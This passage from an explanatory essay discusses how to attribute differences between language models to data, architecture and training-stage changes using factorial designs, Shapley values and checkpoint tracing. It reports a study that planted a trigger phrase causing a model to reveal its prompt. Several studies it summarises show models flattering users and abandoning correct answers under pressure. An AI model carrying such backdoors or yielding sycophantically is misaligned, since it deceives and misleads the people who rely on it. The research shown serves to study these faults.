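The margin of error for these means, adjusted for the study's 15 comparisons, is about 0.0043 nats. Every main effect except the gate's is well outside it. Six of the ten two-way effects are too, but each of those is aliased with a three-way effect.

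| Pair | Mean two-way effect | Its alias |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, hybrid | +0.0122 | Gate, normalization, experts |
| Gate, Muon | +0.0116 | Normalization, experts, hybrid |
| Normalization, experts | −0.0111 | Gate, Muon, hybrid |
| Muon, experts | −0.0092 | Gate, normalization, hybrid |
| Gate, experts | −0.0068 | Muon, normalization, hybrid |
| Gate, normalization | −0.0052 | Muon, experts, hybrid |

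Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine, and the published effects support this, since the main effects account for about 96 percent of the variance among the 16 recipes' mean losses. But for the smaller changes, the interactions are large relative to the gains. A two-way effect is half the amount by which one change alters the effect of another, so the value of 0.0122 for Muon and the hybrid means that adding Muon changes the hybrid's effect by about 0.024 nats. If the three-way effects are negligible, the hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 nats without Muon but by only 0.024 with it. Extra normalization lowers the loss by 0.008 nats without experts and by 0.031 with them. A team that tested normalization only in a dense model might reject it, even though it would help a model with experts.

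### The gate that helped only by itself

Adding the gate to the recipe with all five changes off lowered the loss by 0.019 nats at seed 0, about as much as extra normalization does on average. Averaged over the 16 recipes, however, the gate had almost no effect. A paper that tested only the gate would have reported an improvement, but a developer who already used the other changes might have gained nothing from it. Sengupta notes that the experiment doesn't identify which other change reduces the gate's benefit. Muon is a plausible candidate because its two-way effect with the gate was +0.0116, but the three-way effect of normalization, experts and the hybrid could also produce that number.

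The all-off recipe isn't among the 16, so it also tests the assumption behind the design. If there were only main effects and two-way effects, the gate's effect by itself would be its main effect minus its four two-way effects. At seed 0 this is 0.0021 − 0.0014, or about +0.001 nats, while the measured effect was −0.019. The discrepancy is about four times its standard error, assuming independent errors of the size Sengupta estimated. Effects involving three or more changes therefore probably aren't negligible here. Together they come to about 0.02 nats in this comparison, though each could be small.

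The same discrepancy appears in the gap, which would equal the sum of the five main effects if there were no higher-order effects. At seed 0 the main effects sum to −0.199 nats, but the gap reconstructed from the published figures is about −0.218. The experts' main effect is 44 percent of that gap, Muon's is 22 percent, the hybrid's is 17 percent and normalization's is 9 percent. About 9 percent is left over and can't be attributed to particular changes from these runs.

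A company studying the difference between two of its own models has already trained both, so it can make this check without training another. With an odd number of factors, one of the two models always falls outside a half fraction of this kind. The company can compare that model's measured outcome with the outcome predicted from the half fraction, and train more of the missing recipes if they disagree.

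The recipe with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 at both seeds. This doesn't show that the gate improves this recipe, because Sengupta didn't train one with the other four changes and no gate. Training that one extra recipe would give the gate's leave-one-out effect.

Errors in the code can also produce apparent effects. During development, Sengupta found that a normalization program let the model use information from the next token at one data width, which made the loss misleadingly low. Tests at smaller sizes had missed the error. Sengupta fixed it before the final runs and recommends checking for it at the model's actual size. In a factorial experiment, an error like this in code that only one switch uses would affect half of the recipes and look like a large, consistent main effect. Repeating the runs with new seeds would reproduce it.

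### Estimating noise with and without repeats

After training each recipe once, Sengupta had 16 outcomes and 16 quantities to estimate: an average, five main effects and ten two-way effects. The estimates reproduced the outcomes exactly, which left nothing from which to measure noise. Statisticians often use Lenth's method in this situation. It assumes that most of the true effects are zero, so that the typical size of the small estimates reflects noise. With the 15 effects from seed 0, it works as follows:

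1. Take the median size of the effects, 0.0094, and multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0141. The factor of 1.5 converts the median size of random errors into approximately their standard deviation.
2. Discard every effect larger than 2.5 times this value, or 0.035. This removes the experts, Muon and the hybrid.
3. Take the median size of the remaining 12 effects, 0.0068, and multiply it by 1.5 again.

Lenth's method gives a standard error of 0.0102 nats for each effect. With 16 runs, the standard error of an effect is half the standard deviation of a single run, which would therefore be about 0.020 nats. The repeated runs gave a standard deviation of only 0.0036 nats. Lenth's method overestimated the noise almost sixfold because it treated many small but real effects as noise.

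With the second estimate of noise, extra normalization and several interactions were distinguishable from zero, as well as the three largest effects, which were the only ones distinguishable with the first. A team that relied on the first estimate, which was too high, might have wrongly reported that the changes don't interact.

In the complete experiment, each estimated effect has a variance of 4σ²/N. With 32 runs and a standard deviation σ of 0.0036 nats, the standard error of each effect is 0.0013 nats, compared with 0.0051 for the difference between two single runs. The largest two-way effects would be hard to detect from one set of four single runs, where their standard error would be 0.0036.

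Sengupta's estimate of noise assumes that every recipe is equally noisy, which two seeds per recipe can't test. Recipes with the same seed also used the same training data in the same order, so their errors may be related. Publishing the results for each seed helps readers judge this. The 15 effects correlate at 0.996 between seeds, and the ten two-way effects alone correlate at 0.94, so the interactions are unlikely to be accidents of a single seed.

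### Seven years of models and data

Factors in a factorial experiment can have more than two versions. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used one public model recipe and one public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. Pairing every recipe with every corpus gives 49 combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in architecture, optimizer and settings. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a classifier trained to select useful text.

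Patel and Han compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed set of texts would have favored the corpora most similar to those texts. For training runs of 10^19 operations, they report a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× from better data and 3.7× from better models. They trained the grid at about a third of that compute, and report that adding one number for the model recipe and one for the corpus explains 88 percent of the variance in scores across it. They conclude from this that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

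The 88 percent is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the other 12 percent combines interactions with noise and the figure doesn't show how much of it is noise. Patel and Han acknowledge that benchmark scores are noisier than loss, and they ran multiple seeds to get cleaner bounds. If two runs of the same cell typically differ by as much as the unexplained part, there may be no interaction. If they barely differ, nearly all of the 12 percent is interaction. Comparing repeated runs of even a dozen of the 49 cells would give an estimate of the noise.

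Interactions can also be large enough to change the split even when an additive formula explains most of the variance. In the invented table of eight recipes, the three main effects account for 85 percent of the variance, yet the share of the gap credited to the new data ranges from 17 to 83 percent depending on the order in which the changes are applied. In a more extreme case, two changes raise a score only when applied together, and an additive formula still explains 67 percent of the variance among the four recipes.

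The two multipliers need a similar check. Their product is about 44×, but Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years. They note in a footnote that the joint rate isn't the product of the separate rates. The 44× and 15× totals are calculated from their figures and don't appear in the essay.

The reason for the difference depends on what Patel and Han held fixed, and they don't say which corpus they used to compare models or which model recipe they used to compare corpora. If they held the other factor at its 2019 version, the multipliers are first-in effects, and a product above the joint gain means that better data and better models partly duplicate each other. If they held it at its 2025 version, the multipliers are leave-one-out effects, and the same excess means that the improvements depend on each other. The multipliers could also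 be averages over the grid, in which case much of the difference might come from noise or from how they estimated the joint rate.

First-in and leave-one-out effects give the same range of possible shares. If the joint gain is 15×, switching in one order attributes 12× to data and 1.25× to models, while the reverse order attributes 4.1× to data and 3.7× to models. On a log scale, data's share is 92 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second. Data accounts for more than half of the gain in both orders, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

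Patel and Han also report "3.24x more" gains from data than from models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because successive gains multiply, comparing their logarithms makes more sense. A 12.0× gain is 3.6 doublings of efficiency and a 3.7× gain is 1.9 doublings, so data contributed about 1.9 times as much as models.

The result also applies only to small training runs, as Patel and Han acknowledge. They argue that the main value of many model improvements was to make much larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A grid of small runs does not measure this benefit, or any extra savings that an improvement brings only at larger scales. Careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have more capacity and need more text than strict filtering leaves. All three points suggest that data's share would be lower for leading models,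 but nobody has published a grid at that scale.

The results also depend on the starting point. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the grid leaves out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which accounts for most of the progress in the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. The two studies can both be right, since Gundlach and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023 and the grid starts in 2019.

### Several experiments in one pretraining run

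*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) studied ten changes to the training data with a single modified run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using an existing model as the baseline. One run was enough because each change had its own outcome. For example, one change added texts about fictional people and things to test whether the model could answer questions about them. Another inserted answers to benchmark questions to measure how much this inflated the benchmark score. A third planted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its prompt. Together, the ten changes affected 1.8 percent of the 210 billion training tokens.

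Comparing the modified model with the baseline gives the effect of each change on its own outcome if the other nine changes don't affect that outcome. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent when the distribution of each experiment's outcome is the same whichever other experiments are in the run. Each change's first-in and leave-one-out effects are then equal.

They tested for interference with short additional runs:

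1. Take a checkpoint of the baseline model from partway through pretraining.
2. Continue training it briefly with data from one experiment in place of about 1 percent of the usual text.
3. Measure the outcomes of all ten experiments.
4. Repeat for each experiment, and once more with the data from all of them together.

This gives a table in which each row is a kind of training data and each column is an outcome. If the experiments don't interfere, the only nonzero entries should be each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and training on everything together should give about the same values as training on each experiment separately.

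To show that the test can detect interference, Bordt and Pawelczyk first applied it to ordinary benchmarks. Training on the answers to the science benchmark ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects of the ten experiments on one another, although the test wasn't suitable for the one on verbatim memorization. The modified run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. Its accuracy on benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments was 55.15 percent, compared with 55.51 percent for the baseline.

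This is good evidence that small, unrelated changes can be tested in the same training run. It is weaker evidence about interactions that develop slowly, because the test uses a short period of training from an existing checkpoint. The test also measures each experiment alone and all of them together, so opposite interactions could cancel out. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior or when one changes a large part of the data.

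All of the chatbot team's changes may affect sycophancy, and the team wants to divide the increase among them. A single run with every change on is the target recipe, so comparing it with the old model gives only the total increase. The team could still use such a run to study side effects that clearly come from one change, such as whether the model has memorized a newly added document.

### All combinations of eight groups of data

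At the other extreme, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on every combination of eight groups of training data. The task was arithmetic with worked steps. The training problems had two, three, four or five operators, and Heidari and colleagues randomly split each of these four sets in half to make the eight groups. They trained on all 256 combinations with three seeds each, for a total of 768 runs, and tested the models every two passes through the data.

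The complete table gives exact Shapley values at every stage of training. For test problems with five operators, training problems with three and four operators contributed early on, but their contribution later leveled off or fell, and five-operator training problems became the most important group. Splitting the accuracy at an early checkpoint would therefore credit different data than splitting it at the end of training.

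The interaction between the two halves of the five-operator data changed sign during training. Around the time the model learned the task, each half helped more if the other was present. By the end, adding one half raised accuracy by about 20 points less if the other was present (an average interaction of about −0.20, with all three seeds between −0.22 and −0.17). This makes sense if the model initially needs many examples to learn the method, but either half is nearly enough after longer training.

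Interactions also changed in importance, accounting for about 66 percent of the variance across combinations at their peak and about 22 percent at the last checkpoint. A finding that changes are "mostly additive" may therefore hold only for models trained for a similar length of time. Researchers who save checkpoints during a factorial experiment can check this without further training.

Heidari and colleagues used other experiments to test whether a fitted formula can replace the complete table. Instead of ignoring interactions among many groups, their formula assumes that the interactions follow a simple pattern. In one version, the predicted outcome is a sum of a few products:

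v(z) = Σᵣ (αᵣ₁ + βᵣ₁z₁) × (αᵣ₂ + βᵣ₂z₂) × … × (αᵣₖ + βᵣₖzₖ)

Here zⱼ is 1 if the training data include group j and 0 otherwise, and the α and β values come from fitting the measured outcomes. If the model can answer a question only after training on all of groups 1 to 4, the effect is a four-way interaction, but the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ describes it completely.

A task with 24 groups has about 16.8 million combinations. Heidari and colleagues trained small Transformers on 1,024 of them and predicted the outcomes of others. The error was 67 percent of the variance for an additive formula, 35 percent for a formula with all pairwise interactions, and 7 percent for a version of the new method. However, they had designed the task to contain strong interactions by giving some groups identical information and making others useful only in combination. In a more ordinary test, they fine-tuned the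 language model Qwen2-7B on different mixtures of facts about sport and music. The additive formula explained 58 percent of the variance in new outcomes, and the product formula explained 67 percent.

The paper also gives an example of how Shapley values can fail as predictions. Suppose a model succeeds only if its data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the values of any two groups sum to 1/2. But the model succeeds with four of the six possible pairs and fails with the other two. A developer choosing which data to keep needs the predicted outcome of each combination, which the four Shapley values don't provide.

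### Scale, outcomes and bundled changes

All of these studies used models far smaller than today's leading models. The largest complete grids cover tasks where each training run takes very little compute. Sixteen pretraining runs like those in the misalignment experiment by Tice and colleagues would take about 320,000 hours on an H100 processor, before any repeats. Interactions measured in small models can suggest which combinations to test in larger ones, but Sengupta's results, for example, don't show that Muon would still halve the hybrid's benefit in a model a thousand times as large.

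The studies with the most factors also provide little evidence about the kind of behavior that worried the chatbot team. Sengupta measured loss, Patel and Han measured scores on easy benchmarks, and Heidari and colleagues measured performance mostly on arithmetic, reasoning and prediction tasks. Loss changes smoothly and has little noise, which makes small interactions easy to detect. The rate of a rare behavior is noisier, and a change that barely affects loss may strongly affect that rate. Bordt and Pawelczyk studied planted misbehavior, but their design assumes that the changes don't interact.

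Many of the switches bundle several changes, as the experts do in Sengupta's experiment. His hybrid also changes how the remaining attention layers encode token positions. In Patel and Han's grid, one year's model recipe can differ from the previous year's in architecture, optimizer, initialization and training schedule at once, so a developer who adopts only the architecture can't expect the same gain.

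Behavioral studies can save compute by varying mostly the later stages of training. To cover all eight combinations of D, F and R, the chatbot team needs only two pretrained models, one with the old data and one with the new, and can then apply the four combinations of fine-tuning set and reward to copies of each. Estimating the effects of F and R therefore takes relatively little compute. The estimate of D's effect still depends on just two pretraining runs, however, and any difference between them caused by their seeds appears in all four comparisons. More fine-tuning runs don't reduce that error, so a team that wants a reliable estimate of D's effect has to repeat the pretraining.

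## Tracing a behavior through the stages of training

Developers often keep a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the end of each stage of training. Anyone with access to these checkpoints can test them to see when a behavior appeared, without any new training runs. Researchers use these tests to decide whether pretraining, fine-tuning or preference training caused the behavior. This is a sequential decomposition whose factors are whole stages. The reference recipe stops after pretraining, and the target recipe includes every stage.

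Each training stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, which suggests a natural order for splitting up a difference in behavior. But the change in behavior across a stage usually differs from the effect of skipping that stage.

### The change across a stage and the effect of skipping it

Suppose that after pretraining a model goes through supervised fine-tuning (S), preference training (P) and reinforcement learning (RL). Write y(S) for the outcome after fine-tuning only, y(S, P) for the outcome after the first two stages, and so on. Two quantities could describe the effect of fine-tuning:

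change across the stage = y(S) − y(none)

change lost by skipping it = y(S, P, RL) − y(P, RL)

The first is a first-in effect, and the second is a leave-one-out effect. The saved checkpoints provide every outcome except y(P, RL), which requires a model that went straight from pretraining to preference training. The two effects are guaranteed to be equal only for the last stage, where both compare the same two models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models along five different paths because a single sequence can't separate a stage's effect from what the model inherited.

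Skipping a stage can also change what the next one does. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning on search tasks, without fine-tuning first, produced fewer correctly formatted outputs and more that were cut off. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a general reason for such effects. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own outputs, so earlier training changes the data it learns from. In the paper's experiments, checkpoints with the same accuracy but different earlier training responded very differently to the same kind of reinforcement learning, so a test score at the end of a stage can miss differences that affect the next one.

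Some researchers do train models that skip a stage. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) takes checkpoints from various points in pretraining and gives each one reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. With the untouched checkpoint, these models cover all four combinations in a two-factor experiment, so researchers can calculate the effect of each stage with and without the other.

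Tracing the difference between two models stage by stage can also mislead by attributing a change to a stage that was identical for both. In the 4chan experiment, both models went through the same preference training, but the 4chan model was more toxic than the other before it and less toxic after it. A stage-by-stage trace would attribute the whole interaction of −19.5 points to preference training, even though the final difference is entirely an effect of the pretraining data.

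The chatbot team could make the same mistake. Suppose its new model is 12 points more sycophantic than its old one after fine-tuning and 20 points more after reinforcement learning. The new reward may not have caused the extra 8 points, because training both models with the old reward might have widened the difference just as much.

### Sycophancy in three open model families

Researchers commonly blame preference training for sycophancy, because the people who compare responses often prefer the more agreeable one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by testing three open model families after each stage: SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used three tests:

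- Factual pushback: how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues for a wrong one.
- Opinion: how often a model agrees with users who have described their background and beliefs. There are two possible answers, so 50 percent is neutral.
- Social: how often a model's advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

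| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
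| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives the model credit for answers that a program can check. SmolLM3's last step is averaging the weights of two checkpoints, which isn't a training stage.

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and fine-tuning establish most of the sycophancy, and that preference training plays a secondary role.

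The social test supports them best. Scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the pretrained and fine-tuned checkpoints, while preference training changed them by −2.4 to +4.0 points. The size of the first increase depends on which responses are counted. Pretrained models often produce rambling responses, and their scores include only the coherent ones, which were a minority. If all responses are counted, the pretrained Olmo 3 scores about 37 percent instead of 53, and its rise during fine-tuning grows from 31 to 47 points.

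The averaged social score also misses some effects of preference training. It combines four measures but excludes how indirectly a model answers people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised that measure by 18 points for Olmo 3 and by 16 for Tülu 3, while Tülu 3's combined score fell by 0.8 points.

### The choice of zero

The 92 percent figure measures sycophancy from a score of zero. Measured the same way, the pretrained model behind Tülu 3 already had 78 percent of the preference-trained model's score on the opinion test. A later stage that changed nothing would leave the model at 78 percent, so 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds.

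An analyst could instead divide only the rise since pretraining. For Tülu 3, the opinion score rose 21.4 points, from 72.1 to 93.5. Fine-tuning added 12.7 points, preference training 7.2 and the last stage 1.5, so preference training accounts for about a third of the rise. The same comparison produced the lowest of the nine ratios, 92 percent.

Of the 21.9-point rise in Olmo 3's sycophancy on this test, 8.0 points came from fine-tuning, 2.2 from preference training and 11.7 from reinforcement learning, the last stage. A developer who read only that sycophancy is well established by the end of fine-tuning might overlook the stage that added the most.

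A third starting point is 50 percent, the neutral score, because a model that scored zero would contradict every user and so would also be biased. The next table divides the final opinion scores in all three ways. Some rows don't sum to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Measured from | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 0% | 77% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
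| Tülu 3 | 50% (neutral) | 51% | 29% | 17% | 3% |
| Tülu 3 | Pretrained score | | 59% | 34% | 7% |
| Olmo 3 | 0% | 77% | 9% | 2% | 13% |
| Olmo 3 | 50% (neutral) | 50% | 18% | 5% | 27% |
| Olmo 3 | Pretrained score | | 37% | 10% | 53% |

The steps in percentage points are the same throughout, and only the total they are compared with differs. The neutral score is a sensible starting point for explaining why the released model agrees with users so much. The pretrained score suits a developer who wants to know what post-training added. Preference training has a smaller share than fine-tuning in every row, so the claim that it isn't the main cause holds here, but a third of the rise is still substantial. On a log-odds scale, Tülu 3's fine-tuning and preference training account for almost equal shares of the rise, at 45 and 42 percent.

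On the factual test, every final model was less sycophantic than its pretrained version, so there is no overall increase to divide among the stages. Whether fine-tuning appears to raise or lower sycophancy also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. SmolLM3's score fell from 65.9 percent after pretraining to 24.5 percent after midtraining, then rose to 53.4 percent after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore added about 29 points to the midtrained model's score, but the fine-tuned model scored 12.5 points lower than the pretrained one.

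Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly training examples activated it. Fine-tuning and preference examples activated it about equally in two of the three families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This is weak evidence about causes, because one preference pair may change a model more than one fine-tuning example does. In all three families, the preferred responses activated the direction more than the rejected ones, so preference training also pushed the models toward it.

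Other AI models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those models had been through preference training and may have passed on sycophancy they learned from it. A stage-by-stage trace would attribute all of that sycophancy to fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence because the training recipes of the models that wrote the data aren't public.

### How much a model yields, and on which questions

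In a much larger study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. A lineage is the path from one pretrained model to one released model. Each trial starts with a short story in which someone describes something they did. Huang and Cai write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. They measure yielding as how much more often the model abandons the first verdict after the opinion than after the neutral remark.

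Most of the lineages already yielded before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the measure rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland, the measure stayed low until fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, the measure changed by a median of 11 points between the pretrained and released models, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

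The results for individual questions were different. Two models can yield equally often on average but on different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. In one story, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user's opinion raised the chance of abandoning the verdict from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3, but only from 49 to 60 percent in Llama 3.1 Instruct.

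Huang and Cai tested how well each earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the released model yields on. Some verdicts are easy to dislodge even without pressure, so they first predict the released model's pattern from the checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then add the checkpoint's own pattern of yielding and calculate

I = 1 − (error with the pattern) / (error without it)

A value of 0 means that the pattern doesn't improve the prediction, and 1 means that the prediction is perfect. For Tülu 3 8B, the values were:

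| Source of the prediction | Share of the remaining error removed |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 3% |
| Tülu 3 after fine-tuning | 44% |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 85% |
| Meta's model, from the same pretrained model | 19% |

Different stages of training can therefore account for different parts of one behavior. How much a model yields on average is mostly set before post-training, while which questions it yields on is determined during post-training. A team that wants to lower the average might look at pretraining and midtraining data, but it should use the model's own late checkpoints to find the questions that need checking. For Tülu 3 70B, the preference-trained checkpoint correctly identified 90 percent of the questions in the fifth on which the final model yielded most. A different model trained from the same starting point identified 50 percent, and chance would give 20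 percent.

The percentages in the table don't show how much of the pattern each stage caused, so the figures of 41 percent for fine-tuning and 41 percent for preference training aren't their contributions. The preference-trained checkpoint is one stage away from the released model, and any checkpoint that close should resemble it. Meta's model is a better comparison because it has the same starting point but different post-training. But its data, methods and length of training all differ from Tülu 3's, so Huang and Cai don't claim to have isolated a cause.

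The comparison also lacks a second Tülu 3, trained by the same recipe with a new random seed. If two such models gave in on quite different questions, part of the difference from Meta's model would be due to chance. The published margins of error cover variation among questions but not among training runs.

The five RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 skip fine-tuning and preference training. In a similar calculation covering 13 kinds of user pressure, the pretrained model's pattern removed between 33 and 94 percent of the remaining error for these models, compared with 4 and 9 percent for the two Olmo 3 models that had the usual post-training. This fits the idea that fine-tuning and preference training rewrite the pattern, although RL-Zero also uses different reinforcement-learning data.

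*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that yielding begins early. It tested 13 checkpoints from 5 lineages and found that pretrained models rarely drop an answer when the user objects, while every post-trained model does. The results may differ because the studies define yielding differently. According to Huang and Cai, that study measured how often a model gives up its own correct answer when the user merely challenges it. Huang and Cai's main measure uses an answer they wrote for the model and a user who states the opposite verdict. In Olmo 3's midtraining, such opinions already had an effect of 59 points, while bare challenges such as "Are you sure?" had none. The stage at which sycophancy appears therefore depends on what the user does in the test.

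### Swapping the fine-tuning data between pretrained models

A crossed design can separate stages that a single lineage can't. Itzhak and colleagues used one to study 32 cognitive biases, combining OLMo-7B and T5-11B with the instruction datasets Tulu-2 and Flan. For each bias, they compared the model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one containing something irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number that might influence an estimate. The scores run from −1 to 1.

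To compare whole patterns of bias, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and checked which models lay close together. They grouped the models first by pretrained model and then by instruction data. A silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits, and is near 1 if each model is much closer to its own group than to the other and near 0 if the groups overlap.

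| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by pretrained model fitted better than grouping by instruction data, and only the grouping by pretrained model was significantly better than shuffled labels. When the analysis used thousands of scores for separate scenarios instead of 32 averages, grouping by instruction data also became significant, but grouping by pretrained model still fitted better (0.066 against 0.034). Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining.

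The ranking is convincing for these models, but the effect is modest. A silhouette score of 0.104 means that the groups overlap a lot, and models with the same pretraining were only about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest. The scores also can't show what share of a difference came from each training stage, such as whether pretraining is responsible for 80 percent of the biases. To work that out, someone would have to calculate main effects and interactions from the four average scores for each bias.

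For one bias, the swap reverses the conclusion a stage-by-stage trace would give. People judging whether an argument is logically valid tend to be swayed by how believable its conclusion is. On one measure of this bias, both pretrained models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After fine-tuning by their original developers, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. A trace would attribute the whole difference to fine-tuning. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based models stayed positive, which suggests that the pretrained model largely determined the direction of the bias that fine-tuning brought out.

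The experiment includes only two pretrained models, which differ in architecture and size as well as data, so "pretraining" here covers all three. Itzhak and colleagues also used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices may have limited how far fine-tuning could change the biases. They found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, which makes it less likely that the low-rank method explains the result. However, that check also used only two pretrained models, and they didn't control the fine-tuning.

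### A stage whose effect depends on earlier training

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or over repeated attempts, usually by training it on its own outputs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested its effect on models that already had a known fault. To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned models on conversations in which the model confirms a user's correct answer to a math problem. The models then began to confirm wrong answers too. Next, they applied consistency training and measured how often the models still confirmed wrong answers.

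They compared the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with Meta's instruction-tuned versions. On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points in the pretrained versions and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones. The interaction between instruction tuning and consistency training is therefore −0.2 − 19.8 = −20.0 points, about as large as the effect of consistency training on the pretrained versions.

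The Shapley value of consistency training is 9.8 points, which doesn't match its effect in either kind of model. A study that used only instruction-tuned models would have found that consistency training doesn't increase sycophancy.

Africa and Mani attribute the protection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the instruction-tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. They also warn that some developers apply consistency training before reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their experiment doesn't show whether the later stage would remove the added sycophancy.

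### The order of training as a factor

Shapley values average over the orders in which an analyst can switch factors on, which affect only how the difference is divided among those factors. They leave the order of the training stages unchanged. That order is part of the training recipe, and changing it can produce a different model.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, directly measured the effect of training order. They fine-tuned models on several types of question generated from the same neuroscience papers and found that the types affected each other unequally. With a 32-billion-parameter model and a fixed number of examples, replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 points. Adding questions that combine several facts lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Examples that criticize a study's methods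 reduced accuracy on the combined-fact questions the most.

Siboni and Rostami then trained smaller models on definitions and critiques in two separate blocks, once in each order. Both orders used the same examples, number of training steps and seeds. They tested the models on questions that were not in the training data and that combine several facts.

| Model size | Definitions last, compared with critiques last | Definitions last, compared with shuffled examples |
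|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | +8.2 points | +4.7 points |
| 4 billion | +9.6 points | +7.8 points |
| 8 billion | +9.6 points | +7.0 points |

These are averages over three seeds, and every margin of error excludes zero. The measured influence of each type on the test questions predicted the effect for this pair quite well, at 7.2 to 8.3 points, but it didn't predict order effects in general.

An analysis whose only factors are the two types of data can't explain this gap of 8 to 10 points, because both recipes include both types. If two recipes differ in the order of their data or stages, the order has to be a separate factor.

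The order of whole stages matters too. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently, and varied the proportion of answers from each group. Without a reasoning step before the answer, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. After supervised fine-tuning, some models had DPO and then GRPO (a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question), while others had GRPO and then DPO. The models that ended with GRPO exaggerated the imbalance less.

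Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its answers to a question are nearly all the same. GRPO then has less effect because the answers differ too little for it to reward some over others. DPO doesn't depend on varied answers, so it keeps its full effect when it comes last. If this explanation is right, the change across the GRPO stage depends on how confident the model was beforehand as well as on the reward.

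The result of a final training stage can also depend on the model's earlier preference. Liu and colleagues started with 11 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data made all of them neutral, but DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. A developer who wants to correct an early bias therefore can't assume that every later stage will correct it equally well.

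### Retraining from a checkpoint to obtain the missing runs

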